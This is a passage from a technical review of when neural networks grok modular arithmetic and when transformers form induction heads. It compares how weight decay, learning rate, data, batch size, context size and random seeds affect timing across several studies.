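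Kataria tested the predictions, with interactions included, by leaving out all runs at one value of a setting and predicting them from the rest. The median error was a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. One prediction in ten was off by a factor of at least 2.5 to 3.4, depending on the setting left out. That is accurate enough to plan a run of the same kind, but the same accuracy may not hold for transformers or other tasks.

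### Too little weight decay and too much

In March, Truong and colleagues varied only weight decay in their one-layer transformer, with ten seeds at each value and a learning rate of 0.001.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean grokking time of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
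| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | none |

When weight decay rose from 0.1 to 1.0, grokking time fell to a sixth, although the clock predicts a tenth. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the norms, but their figures suggest a simpler reason, which is that grokking time includes the time to memorize, and stronger weight decay does not shorten that. Their adjusted averages imply that the delay after memorization fell from roughly 12,000 steps to roughly 1,000, slightly more than the clock predicts. The same effect would help explain Kataria's exponent of −0.64, which also describes grokking time rather than delay.

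None of ten runs with a weight decay of 0.01 grokked within 15,000 steps. Grokking also became less common at lower weight decay in Kataria's sweep, where nearly all networks grokked at 1 or more and fewer than 60% did at 0.1. In one configuration with a weight decay of 0.1, all five seeds grokked, after about 13,000 steps on average, so the data do not support Kataria's claim of a sharp boundary near 1, below which training suppresses generalization however long it lasts. The power law implies that the slowest configurations would need more than 150,000 steps, so many of the networks that failed to grok may only have needed more training.

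Too much weight decay causes a different failure. At a weight decay of 2.0, the transformer's squared norm was about 600 both at memorization and at the end of training. Weight decay had kept the weights from growing as large as they normally do in a memorized solution, so there was nothing left to shrink. Three of the ten runs succeeded, taking more than 40,000 steps, and some of the other seven may have been close when they reached the 50,000-step limit. At 5.0, no norm at memorization is reported, which suggests that the networks never fitted their training data. Longer training is much less likely to help there, as with Manir and Rupa's four-layer network.

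How much weight decay is too much differs widely between setups. For the transformer, it became too strong somewhere between 1 and 2. Ootani's much smaller networks grokked most often at the third of four levels and never at the fourth. Kataria's MLPs mostly still grokked at 3, the highest value in the sweep, although when Kataria repeated one configuration at that value with five seeds, one failed.

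The disagreement remains when runs are compared by ηλ, the product of learning rate and weight decay. In the transformer, all five runs grokked with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 1, but only three of ten did with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 2, although the product was 0.002 in both cases. Kataria reports that nearly all the MLPs with a weight decay of 1 or more grokked at every learning rate, which includes products up to 0.09. Truong and colleagues also tested nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay. If the speed of grokking were proportional to ηλ alone, grokking time multiplied by ηλ would be constant, but the standard deviation of that quantity was about 2.7 times its mean.

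The limit also depends on the optimizer. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the transformer grokked in all five runs with AdamW, but with plain SGD its weights shrank to almost nothing before it had memorized anything. Truong and colleagues conclude that grokking requires an optimizer that, like AdamW, can memorize despite weight decay. This can't be a general rule about AdamW and SGD, because Kim's network grokked with ordinary momentum and a weight decay of 0.0003, over 3,000 times smaller. SGD's failure looks more like another case of weight decay that was too strong for the setup.

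### Why the learning-rate exponents disagree

The clock implies that grokking time scales with learning rate to the power −1, but Kataria found an exponent of −0.50. In March, Truong and colleagues lowered their transformer's learning rate twentyfold, and the grokking time rose from 840 to 100,350 steps, a factor of 119. That corresponds to an exponent of −1.6 over the full range, though the exponent differs between each learning rate in the sweep and the next.

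| Learning rate | Mean grokking time | Exponent relative to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | −1.1 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | −1.6 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | −2.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 (4 of 5 runs) | −1.5 |

The last average leaves out a run that did not grok, so the true slowdown is probably larger. The preprint presents the sweep as confirmation of an exponent of −1, because a straight line through grokking time against 1/η explains 92% of the variance. But that figure is high mainly because the two slowest settings dominate the fit. The line crosses zero near a learning rate of 0.001 and gives a negative grokking time at 0.002.

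Part of the disagreement with Kataria comes from the range of learning rates tested. Kataria's ran from 0.001 to 0.03 and the transformer's from 0.0001 to 0.002, so they hardly overlap. In the transformer, the gain from a higher learning rate was smallest at the top of the range. If the curve continues to flatten at higher rates, an exponent of −0.50 in Kataria's range is unsurprising. High rates also cause instability, and Kataria's 28 diverged runs combined a high learning rate with low weight decay.

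The two studies also treat failed runs and other settings differently. Kataria's exponent is an average over all data fractions and weight decays, and the fit excludes runs that reached the limit. Many of those runs would have had low learning rates, so excluding them pulls the exponent towards zero. Memorization time can also pull it towards zero in fast configurations, where it makes up much of the total time.

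An exponent steeper than −1 needs another explanation. The clock assumes that *N*₀ and *N*₁ stay the same when the learning rate changes, but they can change under AdamW because the balance between the optimizer's steps and weight decay depends on both settings. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm at memorization changes with the learning rate, and that the time needed after the weights have shrunk may matter at very low rates, but they did not isolate either cause. Yet their May preprint, which used similar networks and learning rates, reports an exponent of −1.02 for learning rate and −1.26 for weight decay. Those exponents are for the delay rather than the grokking time.

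An exponent measured in one setup therefore can't be safely applied to another. With Kataria's exponent of −0.50, a twentyfold cut in learning rate would make grokking 4.5 times slower, but in the transformer it became 119 times slower. Someone who used that exponent to set the length of a run at a low learning rate would stop far too early.

### Data fraction and the minimum amount of data

The data fraction has the largest exponent in Kataria's sweep, but the clock doesn't include it. In Kim's theory, too, the amount of data affects which directions the training examples leave free and how far the weights must shrink along them, but not how fast they shrink. Two of the configurations that Kataria repeated with five seeds show the effect of data that the clock omits. Both were trained on addition modulo 113 with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.3.

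The network with a data fraction of 0.5 and a width of 512 grokked after 1,360 steps on average, and the one with a data fraction of 0.3 and a width of 128 took 5,660. With Kataria's median norm ratio of 0.42 and the May preprint's correction factor of 0.21 for MLPs, the clock predicts about 1,400 steps for both, because they have the same learning rate and weight decay. Kataria's power law predicts that the second network takes 4.1 times as many steps as the first, close to the observed 4.2, with a factor of 2.8 from the data fraction and 1.5 from the width.

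The number of training pairs matters as well as the fraction. Truong and colleagues always trained on half the table, but the table grows with the modulus. From modulus 53 to modulus 127, the number of training pairs rose from about 1,400 to about 8,060, and the delay fell from 2,086 steps to 585. Memorization took longer, 1,086 steps instead of 250, so the total time to grok fell by less than a third. The task also matters, since multiplication modulo 97 took 3,920 steps to grok at settings where addition took about 1,700.

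A power law can describe the effect of data only over a limited range. At a data fraction of 0.3, Kataria's exponent implies that removing one percentage point of the table lengthens training by about 7%. Power and colleagues had already found that smaller datasets require more and more training before a network generalizes. But the power law gives a finite grokking time for any fraction above zero, even though a network that has seen very few examples cannot tell the intended rule from many others that fit. Grokking time must therefore rise much faster than the power law predicts near the smallest fraction that allows generalization.

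In *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency*, Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed a reason why grokking requires a minimum amount of data. A network that memorizes has to store every example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a network that has learned the rule needs the same weights however many examples there are. Weight decay favours whichever solution achieves the same training loss with smaller weights. That solution is the rule above a critical dataset size and memorization below it. The theory also implies that a network that has grokked should return to memorizing if training continues on a small enough part of the data, which they call ungrokking.

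On this account, grokking is slow when the dataset is somewhat above the critical size, because the rule has only a small advantage and weight decay pushes towards it weakly. Below the critical size, weight decay doesn't push towards the rule at all, and a longer run only gives the network more time to settle into memorization.

The critical size depends on the task and the network, so a fraction that was enough in one study may be too small in another. Truong and colleagues trained on half the table at modulus 53 with a weight decay of 1, and all seven seeds grokked. Nanda and colleagues, who trained their main network on only 30% of its table, saw no generalization at modulus 53 until they raised the weight decay. The difference in data may explain this, which would fit Kataria's finding that weight decay and data partly substitute for each other, but the two setups differ in other ways.

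When a network trained on a small share of the examples fails to grok, a full test includes both a longer run and a run with more data and otherwise identical settings. If the network with more data groks, the setup can produce the mechanism, and its grokking time gives a lower estimate of how long the first network would have needed to train.

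## What moves the onset of induction heads

Induction heads can form early because a language model usually reads each stretch of its training text only once, so unlike a network that groks, it has no memorized solution that weight decay must first shrink. Its loss also stays well above zero, and the gradient remains the main influence on its weights.

Weight decay is too slow to explain when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained with a learning rate of at most 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1. At their largest batch size, induction heads began to form after about 810 steps. By then, decoupled weight decay could have shrunk the weights by only about 4%.

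Published onsets of induction heads range from about 64 million tokens, in earlier work that Aoyama and colleagues cite, to 5 billion, the upper end of the range that Olsson and colleagues report. Most of this spread seems to come from differences in batch size and context size.

### A law for batch and context size

Aoyama and colleagues trained their small models on web text, with batch sizes from 4 to 512 at a context of 1,024 tokens, and contexts from 4 to 2,048 at a batch size of 16. They left out the three shortest contexts, where no heads formed, and added two larger sizes of their own model and six Pythia models. This gave them 35 models, to which they fitted a power law:

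*N* = e^13.26 × *B*^0.63 × *C*^0.38

*N* is the number of tokens at the onset, *B* the number of sequences in a batch and *C* the context size in tokens. The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Each step covers *B* × *C* tokens, so the onset comes after 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 × *C*^0.62) steps. Doubling the batch size therefore reduces the steps to onset by 23% but increases the tokens by 55%. Doubling the context size reduces the steps by 35% and increases the tokens by 30%.

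For a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024, the law gives 574,000 × 5.74 × 13.9, or about 46 million tokens. For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context of 2,048, it gives 574,000 × 78.8 × 18.1, or about 820 million. These two settings alone make the second onset come 18 times later than the first.

Across the 35 models, the correlation between predicted and measured token counts was 0.986. As a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly fitted the law to 28 of the models and used it to predict the other seven. The law explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in the number of steps. The table compares the law with the measured onsets at six settings, each averaged over three seeds that agreed closely.

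| Batch size | Context | Measured steps | Measured tokens | Tokens according to the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 21 million | 16 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 28 million | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 53 million | 46 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 94 million | 60 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 127 million | 170 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 426 million | 407 million |

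The law's largest error is a factor of 1.6. Some of the error may come from imprecise dating of the onset, since checkpoints after 100 million tokens were 100 million tokens apart. But the savings in steps also shrink at larger context lengths and batch sizes. Doubling the context from 1,024 to 2,048 saved 11% of the steps instead of the predicted 35%, and quadrupling the batch size from 128 to 512 saved 16% instead of the predicted 40%.

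A larger batch brings the onset to an earlier step because it makes the gradient less noisy. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this benefit ends once the gradient is accurate enough, after which the number of steps to onset stays constant. An earlier onset is not a sign of a better model. At a context of 1,024 tokens, batches larger than 64 had an earlier onset, but a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final loss.

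### Model size

Model size had no detectable effect on the onset across the 35 models, which range from 50 million to about 7 billion weights. When Aoyama and colleagues added size to the law, the estimated exponent for size was −0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.130 to 0.125. A model with 100 times as many weights could therefore need anywhere from 45% fewer steps to 78% more. That range is modest compared with the effects of batch and context size, but it doesn't rule out an effect of model size.

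The evidence for models above 350 million weights comes only from Pythia. Those models share the same batch size and context size, which allows a clean comparison across model sizes, but their checkpoints are sparse around the onset. In practice, larger models may still develop induction heads after more tokens, because developers usually train them with larger batches.

### The prediction for Pythia

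The law predicts that induction heads appear after 820 million tokens, or about step 390 in Pythia, but researchers have observed them later. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained small Pythia models and report that induction heads emerge between steps 1,400 and 1,500. That is about 3 billion tokens, between three and four times the law's figure, and it falls within the 2 to 10 billion tokens that other researchers found for Pythia's circuits.

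Much of the gap probably arises because the law predicts when the prefix-matching score starts to rise, not when a head becomes recognizable, which happens later. The choice of metric matters less here. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted for recall accuracy predicts that accuracy starts to rise at about step 450.

The start of the rise in Pythia is uncertain because there is no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000. A version of the law fitted only to the six settings in the table, with no Pythia models, predicts that the rise starts at about 690 million tokens. But both versions of the law assume that larger batches and contexts keep reducing the number of steps needed. If Pythia needed as many steps as the run with a batch size of 512, the rise would start at about 1.7 billion tokens.

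The law's figure is therefore best treated as the earliest plausible onset. A model trained with Pythia's settings that has no induction heads at 1 billion tokens is not late. The 18-fold difference between the two worked cases, combined with the three- to fourfold difference between the start of the rise and a recognizable head, could account for most of the roughly 80-fold range in published onsets.

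### Repetition in the training text

An induction head improves predictions only if pairs of tokens recur within a context. Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs, so Aoyama and colleagues also varied repetition separately. They cut natural text into 64-token chunks and selected among them to vary the share that contained a repeated pair. The prefix-matching score rose more steeply when there was more repetition (rank correlation 0.93). The effect on the onset was not statistically significant (−0.64, *p* = 0.12), though they had too few runs to rule out a moderate effect. When only 30% of the chunks contained a repeated pair, no induction head formed.

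They then described repetition with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is the share of those recurrences that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, the last four tokens are recurrences, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by a different token and the second F by none, so the reliability is 0.5.

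Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. The boundary between models with and without strong induction heads was roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

At a frequency of 0.5, induction heads need a reliability of about 0.20. At 0.1 they need 0.37, and at 0.01 they need 0.89. Reliability matters more because copying does little to improve prediction when a token recurs often but with a different successor each time. Close to the boundary, other properties of the text also mattered. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed in one set of artificial languages only when both a few tokens were very common, as in natural language, and tokens fell into categories whose members had similar successors.

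The formula does not carry over to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, chunks of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. The formula would require a reliability of 0.30 for induction heads to form, yet models trained on this text with a context of 64 tokens formed them. The figures are not fully comparable, because the artificial text had the chosen rates only in the second half of each sequence. The averages may also be misleading, because a minority of passages in natural text repeat far more reliably than the rest.

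Chen and colleagues found evidence that repetitive passages matter for induction heads. They used influence functions to estimate how giving one training example more weight would change an induction head's contribution to the correct prediction. The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence, and the highest-ranked ones were very repetitive, including LaTeX, XML, database records and meaningless repeated strings.

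To test these estimates, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, made induction heads strengthen later, and duplicating those examples made them strengthen sooner. Doing either to random examples had little effect. The team also had a language model write programs that generate repetitive text. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10 to 16% by the end of the test.

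However, no small group of examples was necessary. The scores eventually reached similar levels with and without the influential examples. Influential examples from earlier or later in training worked as well as those from the window, and scores still rose when Chen and colleagues ignored a random 95% of the examples in the window. A corpus with less repetitive text may delay induction heads, but these experiments give little reason to expect that removing a few documents would prevent them.

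The finding that repetitive examples make induction heads appear earlier can be consistent with the finding that repetition affects the slope more than the onset. Chen and colleagues changed the data only for a limited period around emergence, and a steeper rise reaches any given score sooner. Researchers will therefore see heads appear earlier if they date them by a fixed threshold, but may see no change if they date the start of the rise.

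Corpora differ enough in reliability to matter. With the tokenizer of GPT-2, an earlier language model, the average reliability in chunks of 64 tokens is 0.07 in the web text and 0.35 in the Pile, the mixed collection on which Pythia was trained. The Pile's greater repetition should make Pythia's heads strengthen faster, so it cannot explain why they appear later than the law predicts.

### The parts that must come together

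Induction heads are slow to appear because they need several parts that are of little use alone. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) separated these parts in a small two-layer transformer. Each training sequence showed two images of handwritten characters with randomly chosen labels, then repeated one image, whose label the network had to predict. The network first learned to guess between the two labels it had just seen, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a while, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

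Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced some of the network's internal values with those that a perfect circuit would produce, so the network had to learn only the rest. They identified three parts of the circuit: marking each position with the token before it, matching the current token to those marks, and copying the label at the matching position to the output. When they supplied the first part, the abrupt change took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When the network had to learn only matching or only copying, the loss fell smoothly, with little or no plateau.

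A simplified version of their mathematical model shows how a plateau arises. Suppose three numbers *a*, *b* and *c* must multiply to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². The gradient then changes *a* at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*)

Each of *a*, *b* and *c* hardly changes while the other two are small. If all three start at 0.1, they take about 9.5 units of time to reach 0.9. If *b* and *c* are already 1, *a* makes the same rise in only 2.2 units. The change is abrupt because growth in each number speeds up the others.

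Singh and colleagues found that more kinds of image slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. Either change delayed the induction head, because the circuit needs both parts. They suggest that a larger vocabulary might also delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

The slowest part only partly determines when the circuit forms, since the network learned each part much faster in isolation than it learned the complete circuit. A slow part causes extra delay because the other parts receive only a weak gradient until it improves.

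The number of attention heads also affected the timing in this small network. When only one of the eight heads in its second layer was active, the network still solved the task, but later. This need not conflict with the finding about model size, because the smallest language model that Aoyama and colleagues trained already had eight heads per layer.

A test that deletes one head at a time could miss a working induction head, because the remaining heads can make up for its loss. After normal training, the strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and the other seven together matched that without it. Deleting any one of those seven had almost no effect.

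### Why longer contexts can help or delay

The law implies that longer contexts reduce the number of steps. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved the opposite for a simplified transformer that is given *n* pairs of items and labels and must output the label of one item. The time until an induction head forms grows in proportion to *n*², so doubling the number of pairs quadruples the time.

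This network's weights can provably change in only 19 independent ways, however large the network is. In experiments, only three of these mattered, and they correspond to the three parts of the induction head. Training those three alone gave almost the same learning curve as full training.

- At the start, attention spreads evenly over the context, and the output is an average in which the correct label has a share of about 1/*n*. The copying part has a gradient proportional to this share, so it grows in a time proportional to *n*.
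- The matching part relies on the marks that the first layer leaves, and these are also faint averages at this stage. This contributes a second factor of 1/*n*, so matching takes a time proportional to *n*².
- Once copying and matching work, the part that marks each position has a strong gradient and follows quickly.

The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that only the three parts can change, and that each step uses the exact average gradient over all possible data. The last assumption explains much of the conflict with the law. An exact gradient has no noise for extra tokens to reduce, and each sequence contains a single question regardless of length, so a longer context only makes the right item harder to find.

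A longer context makes retrieval harder, but in natural text it also brings more tokens per step and more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues judge that these benefits outweighed the difficulty in most of their runs. They cite Zucchet and colleagues (2025), who found that longer contexts delayed a related mechanism in a synthetic recall task, where the difficulty of retrieval is easier to isolate.

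The onset may move later again at long contexts. Aoyama and colleagues saw signs of this with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, but they do not know whether it holds in general. If it does, the law will predict onsets that are too early for models with longer contexts than those it was fitted to.

### Learning rate, weight decay and initial weights

The law has no term for learning rate or weight decay because Aoyama and colleagues used the same values for every model. Its constant may differ at other values. In the idealized training that Muşat and colleagues analysed, time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps before onset. This is only a rough guide, because the analysis applies to plain gradient descent. Optimizers such as AdamW enlarge small gradients, which could shorten the plateau and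 change the relation.

Induction heads can form without weight decay. Muşat and colleagues included none in their proof, and the networks of Singh and colleagues formed heads with Adam, an optimizer that applies no weight decay by default. The timescale that weight decay sets for grokking therefore does not apply to induction heads.

The size of the initial weights could greatly affect when induction heads appear. In the three-number model, starting at 0.01 instead of 0.1 lengthens the wait from about 9.5 to about 99.5 units, because each gradient contains the product of two small numbers. This tenfold difference may not carry over to real transformers, which have many weights and usually train with an optimizer that rescales gradients.

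Singh and colleagues found more direct evidence that the initial weights matter. They combined an untrained second layer with a trained first layer from another run. The second layer learned much faster when its initial weights were the ones that run had started with. The way the first layer stores information depends on the run's initial weights, and a second layer from a different initialization takes longer to learn to read it.

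If a run uses a different learning rate or initialization from the fitted models, a reference run with the run's own learning rate and initialization predicts the onset of induction heads better than the formula does. Since model size seems to have little effect, the reference model can be small, as long as it has at least two layers and several heads and uses the same data, batch size and context size.

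## How much the random seed changes

The random seed can change when a transition occurs, and can also affect whether it occurs before the run ends. A generous training budget allows for ordinary differences in timing. A run that ends without the transition is a bigger problem, because it can look like evidence that the mechanism never forms.

The random seed controls different things in different studies. Kataria's repeated runs start from different initial weights. Ootani's runs all start from the same pretrained network and differ only in which examples are held out and in the order of the remaining examples, so the variation between runs has partly different causes in the two studies.

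### Timing at settings that work reliably

Kataria reports that grokking time had a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 8% across ten configurations, each trained with five seeds. For example, five runs that grok after 9,000, 9,500, 10,000, 10,500 and 11,000 steps have a coefficient of 8%. The seed had a much smaller effect than the settings, which changed the grokking time by factors of ten or more.

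Kataria gives 18% as the largest coefficient of variation, but one row of the results table has 68%, and no row matches the configuration described as having 18%. The network in the 68% row had the strongest weight decay in the sweep and trained on nearly all the possible examples. It grokked after 350 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 238. A few hundred steps hardly matter to someone planning a run, but one of the five seeds failed to grok. Most of the other rows are between 0 and 14%.

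Truong and colleagues trained ten runs with different seeds at a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. The runs grokked after 1,600 to 2,200 steps, with a mean of 1,840 and a standard deviation of 12% of the mean. All the times are multiples of 200, which suggests that the researchers checked accuracy only every 200 steps. In another of their experiments, ten more runs at the same settings took 2,100 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 18% of the mean, perhaps because the accuracy checks were further apart.

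The delay varies more relative to its mean than the grokking time does. In the first experiment, nine of the ten runs memorized at step 800 and the other at step 1,200. Subtracting these times from the grokking times lowers the mean to 1,000 steps but leaves most of the spread, so the coefficient of variation rises to 19%. Truong and colleagues' May preprint gives a similar figure, about 20%, for the variation in delay at a single setting.

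The weight norm helps to predict how the delay changes with the settings, but it did not explain the differences between these seeds. The formula in the March preprint predicts the longest delay, 1,368 steps, for a run whose measured delay of 800 steps was the shortest of the ten. It predicts the shortest delay, 988 steps, for the run that memorized late, because that run had a much smaller norm when it memorized. The measured delay for that run was 1,000 steps, exactly the average.

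Induction heads also form at similar times across seeds. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three seeds. The 95% intervals for the onset were narrow, and their law fitted well when they estimated it from each seed separately. But three seeds could easily miss a rare late run, and the wide gaps between checkpoints after 100 million tokens could hide smaller differences.

### Wider spread and failures near the boundary

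The outcome depends on the seed in a region between the settings where every seed groks and those where none does. The March preprint by Truong and colleagues gives enough detail to show how the spread across seeds changes as settings approach this region. The table converts their standard deviations into coefficients of variation for the runs that grokked.

| Setting varied | Value | Runs that grokked | Coefficient of variation |
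|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 10% |
| Weight decay | 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 11% |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 10% |
| Weight decay | 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 18% |
| Weight decay | 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 25% |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 5 of 5 | 10% |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 9% |
| Learning rate | 0.0005 | 5 of 5 | 38% |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 5 of 5 | 29% |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 4 of 5 | 18% |

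In both sweeps, the grokking times spread out before any seed failed to grok. The 18% in the last row is probably too low, because it leaves out the run that did not grok. Coefficients from five or ten runs are rough, but a wide spread among successful runs suggests that the settings are near the boundary and that other seeds may fail.

The three runs that grokked at a weight decay of 2 took an average of 43,667 steps, with a standard deviation of 11,108. These figures are possible only if at least one run took more than 50,000 steps, so the limit for these runs must have been higher than the 50,000 that the preprint gives as standard. Without the actual limit, it is hard to tell whether the other seven runs would have grokked with more training.

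Grokking also depends on the seed near a boundary in the amount of training data. Ootani trained networks to compute *ab* + *cd* modulo 10, a task with 10,000 possible inputs. Four of ten seeds grokked with 2,000 training examples, and all ten did with 3,000. For (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) modulo 10, three of ten grokked with 2,000 examples and nine of ten with 3,000. An earlier trial of this second task used only three seeds at 2,000 examples, and none grokked. If the true success rate is 30%, three seeds will all fail about a third of the time, so the trial could easily have led to a false report of absence.

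When every seed fails, the settings are a more likely explanation than bad luck. With about 800 training examples, a network failed to learn *ab* + *cd* with any of ten seeds, but the same network learned it almost perfectly with 4,000 examples. Ootani lists this apparent limit among the false conclusions caused by relying on single seeds. But all ten seeds gave the same result, and enlarging the training set produced the success.

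A seed can also fail repeatedly while others succeed. In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained an image-recognition network on the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet. Each input is a 16 × 16 grid of arrows pointing up or down, and the network classifies the grid as coming from the ordered phase, in which the arrows tend to align, or the disordered phase. The researchers trained the network on 300 grids for 100,000 epochs and induced grokking by multiplying the initial weights by a constant.

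At the larger multipliers, all seeds but one grokked (the main text gives five seeds for this task, while an appendix gives ten). The same seed kept failing as the multiplier changed. Multiplying the initial weights changes their size but not the proportions between them, so an unfavourable starting direction could explain the repeated failure.

This seed may still have learned the task. Manning-Coe and colleagues count a run as grokking only if the delay is longer than the time the network took to fit its training data, so they would exclude a network that generalized early as well as one that never generalized. They report that final accuracies on the Ising task were within 5% of each other, which makes early generalization more likely. On modular addition, every seed reached 100% accuracy, so how much the seed matters also depends on the task.

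### Rounding errors that change the outcome

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. The 32-bit format that Ootani used can represent 16,777,216 and 16,777,218 but not 16,777,217. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and so does adding a second 1. Adding the two 1s together first, and then adding their sum to 16,777,216, gives 16,777,218.

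A processor can split a long sum among several threads that run at the same time. Changing the number of threads changes how the terms are grouped, which can change the last digits of the result. The training procedure is still mathematically the same, but each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a tiny difference can grow over thousands of steps.

Ootani tested whether such differences affect grokking in a network with 11,856 weights that learned addition modulo 10. Ootani trained the network with each of 300 seeds on one, four and 16 threads. The runs with four and 16 threads gave identical results, so the only remaining comparison was between one thread and four. Each pair of runs had the same initial weights, held-out examples and batch order.

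Forty-nine of the 300 seeds changed between success and failure when run with four threads instead of one. One seed's best held-out accuracy fell from 80% to 0%, and another's rose from 25% to 100%. The total number of successes hardly changed, going from 74 to 81.

Ootani then compared a CPU with a GPU, using 100 seeds and a weight decay of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The GPU's reduced-precision mode was off, so both processors used full 32-bit arithmetic. The number of successes was 86 on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, but 19 seeds changed outcome, with 10 succeeding only on the CPU and 9 only on the GPU.

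| Outcome for the same seed | One thread, then four | CPU, then GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Grokked both times | 53 | 76 |
| Grokked only the first time | 21 | 10 |
| Grokked only the second time | 28 | 9 |
| Failed both times | 198 | 5 |
| Total | 300 | 100 |

Ootani checked for a systematic effect with McNemar's test, which considers only the seeds whose outcome changed. If the thread count had no systematic effect, each of these seeds would be equally likely to change in either direction. A split at least as uneven as the observed 21 to 28 would then occur about 39% of the time, so the result is no evidence that one thread count is better. The 95% interval for the difference between thread counts runs from 6.9 percentage points in favour of four threads to 2.2 in favour of one. For the difference between processors, it runs from 7.8 points in favour of the GPU to 9.8 in favour of the CPU.

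Pairing the runs by seed removes the differences between seeds from the comparison. Ootani's early, unpaired observations had suggested that a different thread count cut the success rate from 95% to 55%, and that a GPU cut it to 45%. Neither effect appeared in the paired experiments.

The table also shows that one failed run can reveal little about its seed. Of the 14 seeds that failed on the CPU, nine grokked on the GPU. In total, 19 of the 100 seeds changed outcome, not many fewer than the 25 or so expected if the two outcomes for each seed were unrelated. The thread experiment had 49 changes, compared with about 115 expected if outcomes were unrelated, so the seed mattered more there. One possible reason is that the seed also determines which examples are held out, and some sets may be harder than others.

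Some of the changes come from the threshold. With about 20 held-out examples, one more correct answer can turn a failure into a success. But this cannot explain most of the changes in the thread experiment, where between 45 and 62 seeds changed outcome at every threshold Ootani tried. On average, a seed's best accuracy changed by 17 percentage points, or three to four answers.

These results come from a single-author preprint on an extremely small network. Ootani leaves open whether larger networks are as sensitive, since averaging over many weights may dampen rounding differences. The preprint also has an error in its account of the weight-decay sweep. Ootani describes using ten seeds at each value, but ten runs cannot give the reported 27% success rate at a weight decay of 0.01. That figure appears to come from the thread experiment, where 81 of 300 seeds grokked with four threads.

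A seed alone is therefore not enough to reproduce a run near the boundary, so the record should also include the thread count and processor type. If a run fails, repeating the same seed on different hardware is a simple way to test whether the failure was due to chance.

### Why some runs take longer

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, looked for the point where slow and fast runs separate. They trained the adding network of Nanda and colleagues with 40 seeds and calculated 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, including norms, means and variances. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to these statistics, without using accuracy. The model treats training as a series of moves between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical measurements.

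All 40 runs memorized in the first state and eventually reached the same low-loss state. They took three routes between the two, and the time to reach 90% held-out accuracy differed greatly by route.

| Route after the first state | Runs | Mean epochs to 90% accuracy | Initial fall in the norm (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly to the low-loss state | 2 | 1,810 | 1.68 |
| Through one other state | 34 | 2,950 | 0.59 |
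| Through two other states | 4 | 5,450 | 2.08 |

The differences between routes alone imply a coefficient of variation of about 26%, well above Kataria's median of 8%. Most seeds took similar times, but four, or one in ten, took nearly twice as long as the typical run. Those four would have counted as failures under a training budget only slightly longer than the typical time.

The runs that grokked earliest had an intermediate fall in the norm, and runs with a smaller or larger fall grokked later. This suggests that a faster fall does not always bring earlier grokking, but only two runs took the fastest route.

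Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and if spending more time in it is associated with later convergence. In their regression, the share of time that a run spent in each state accounted for 98% of the variance in convergence time. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the shares cover the whole run, so a run that converges late has necessarily spent more of its time in the earlier states. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the regression is not a forecast. It also cannot show that the detours cause the delay.

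Their changes to the training setup are more informative. They added layer normalization, which keeps the values inside the network at a standard scale, and used smaller batches. With both changes, the network converged about 30 times faster and took the same route on every seed. Part of the speed-up may come from measuring time in epochs, since smaller batches mean more training steps per epoch.

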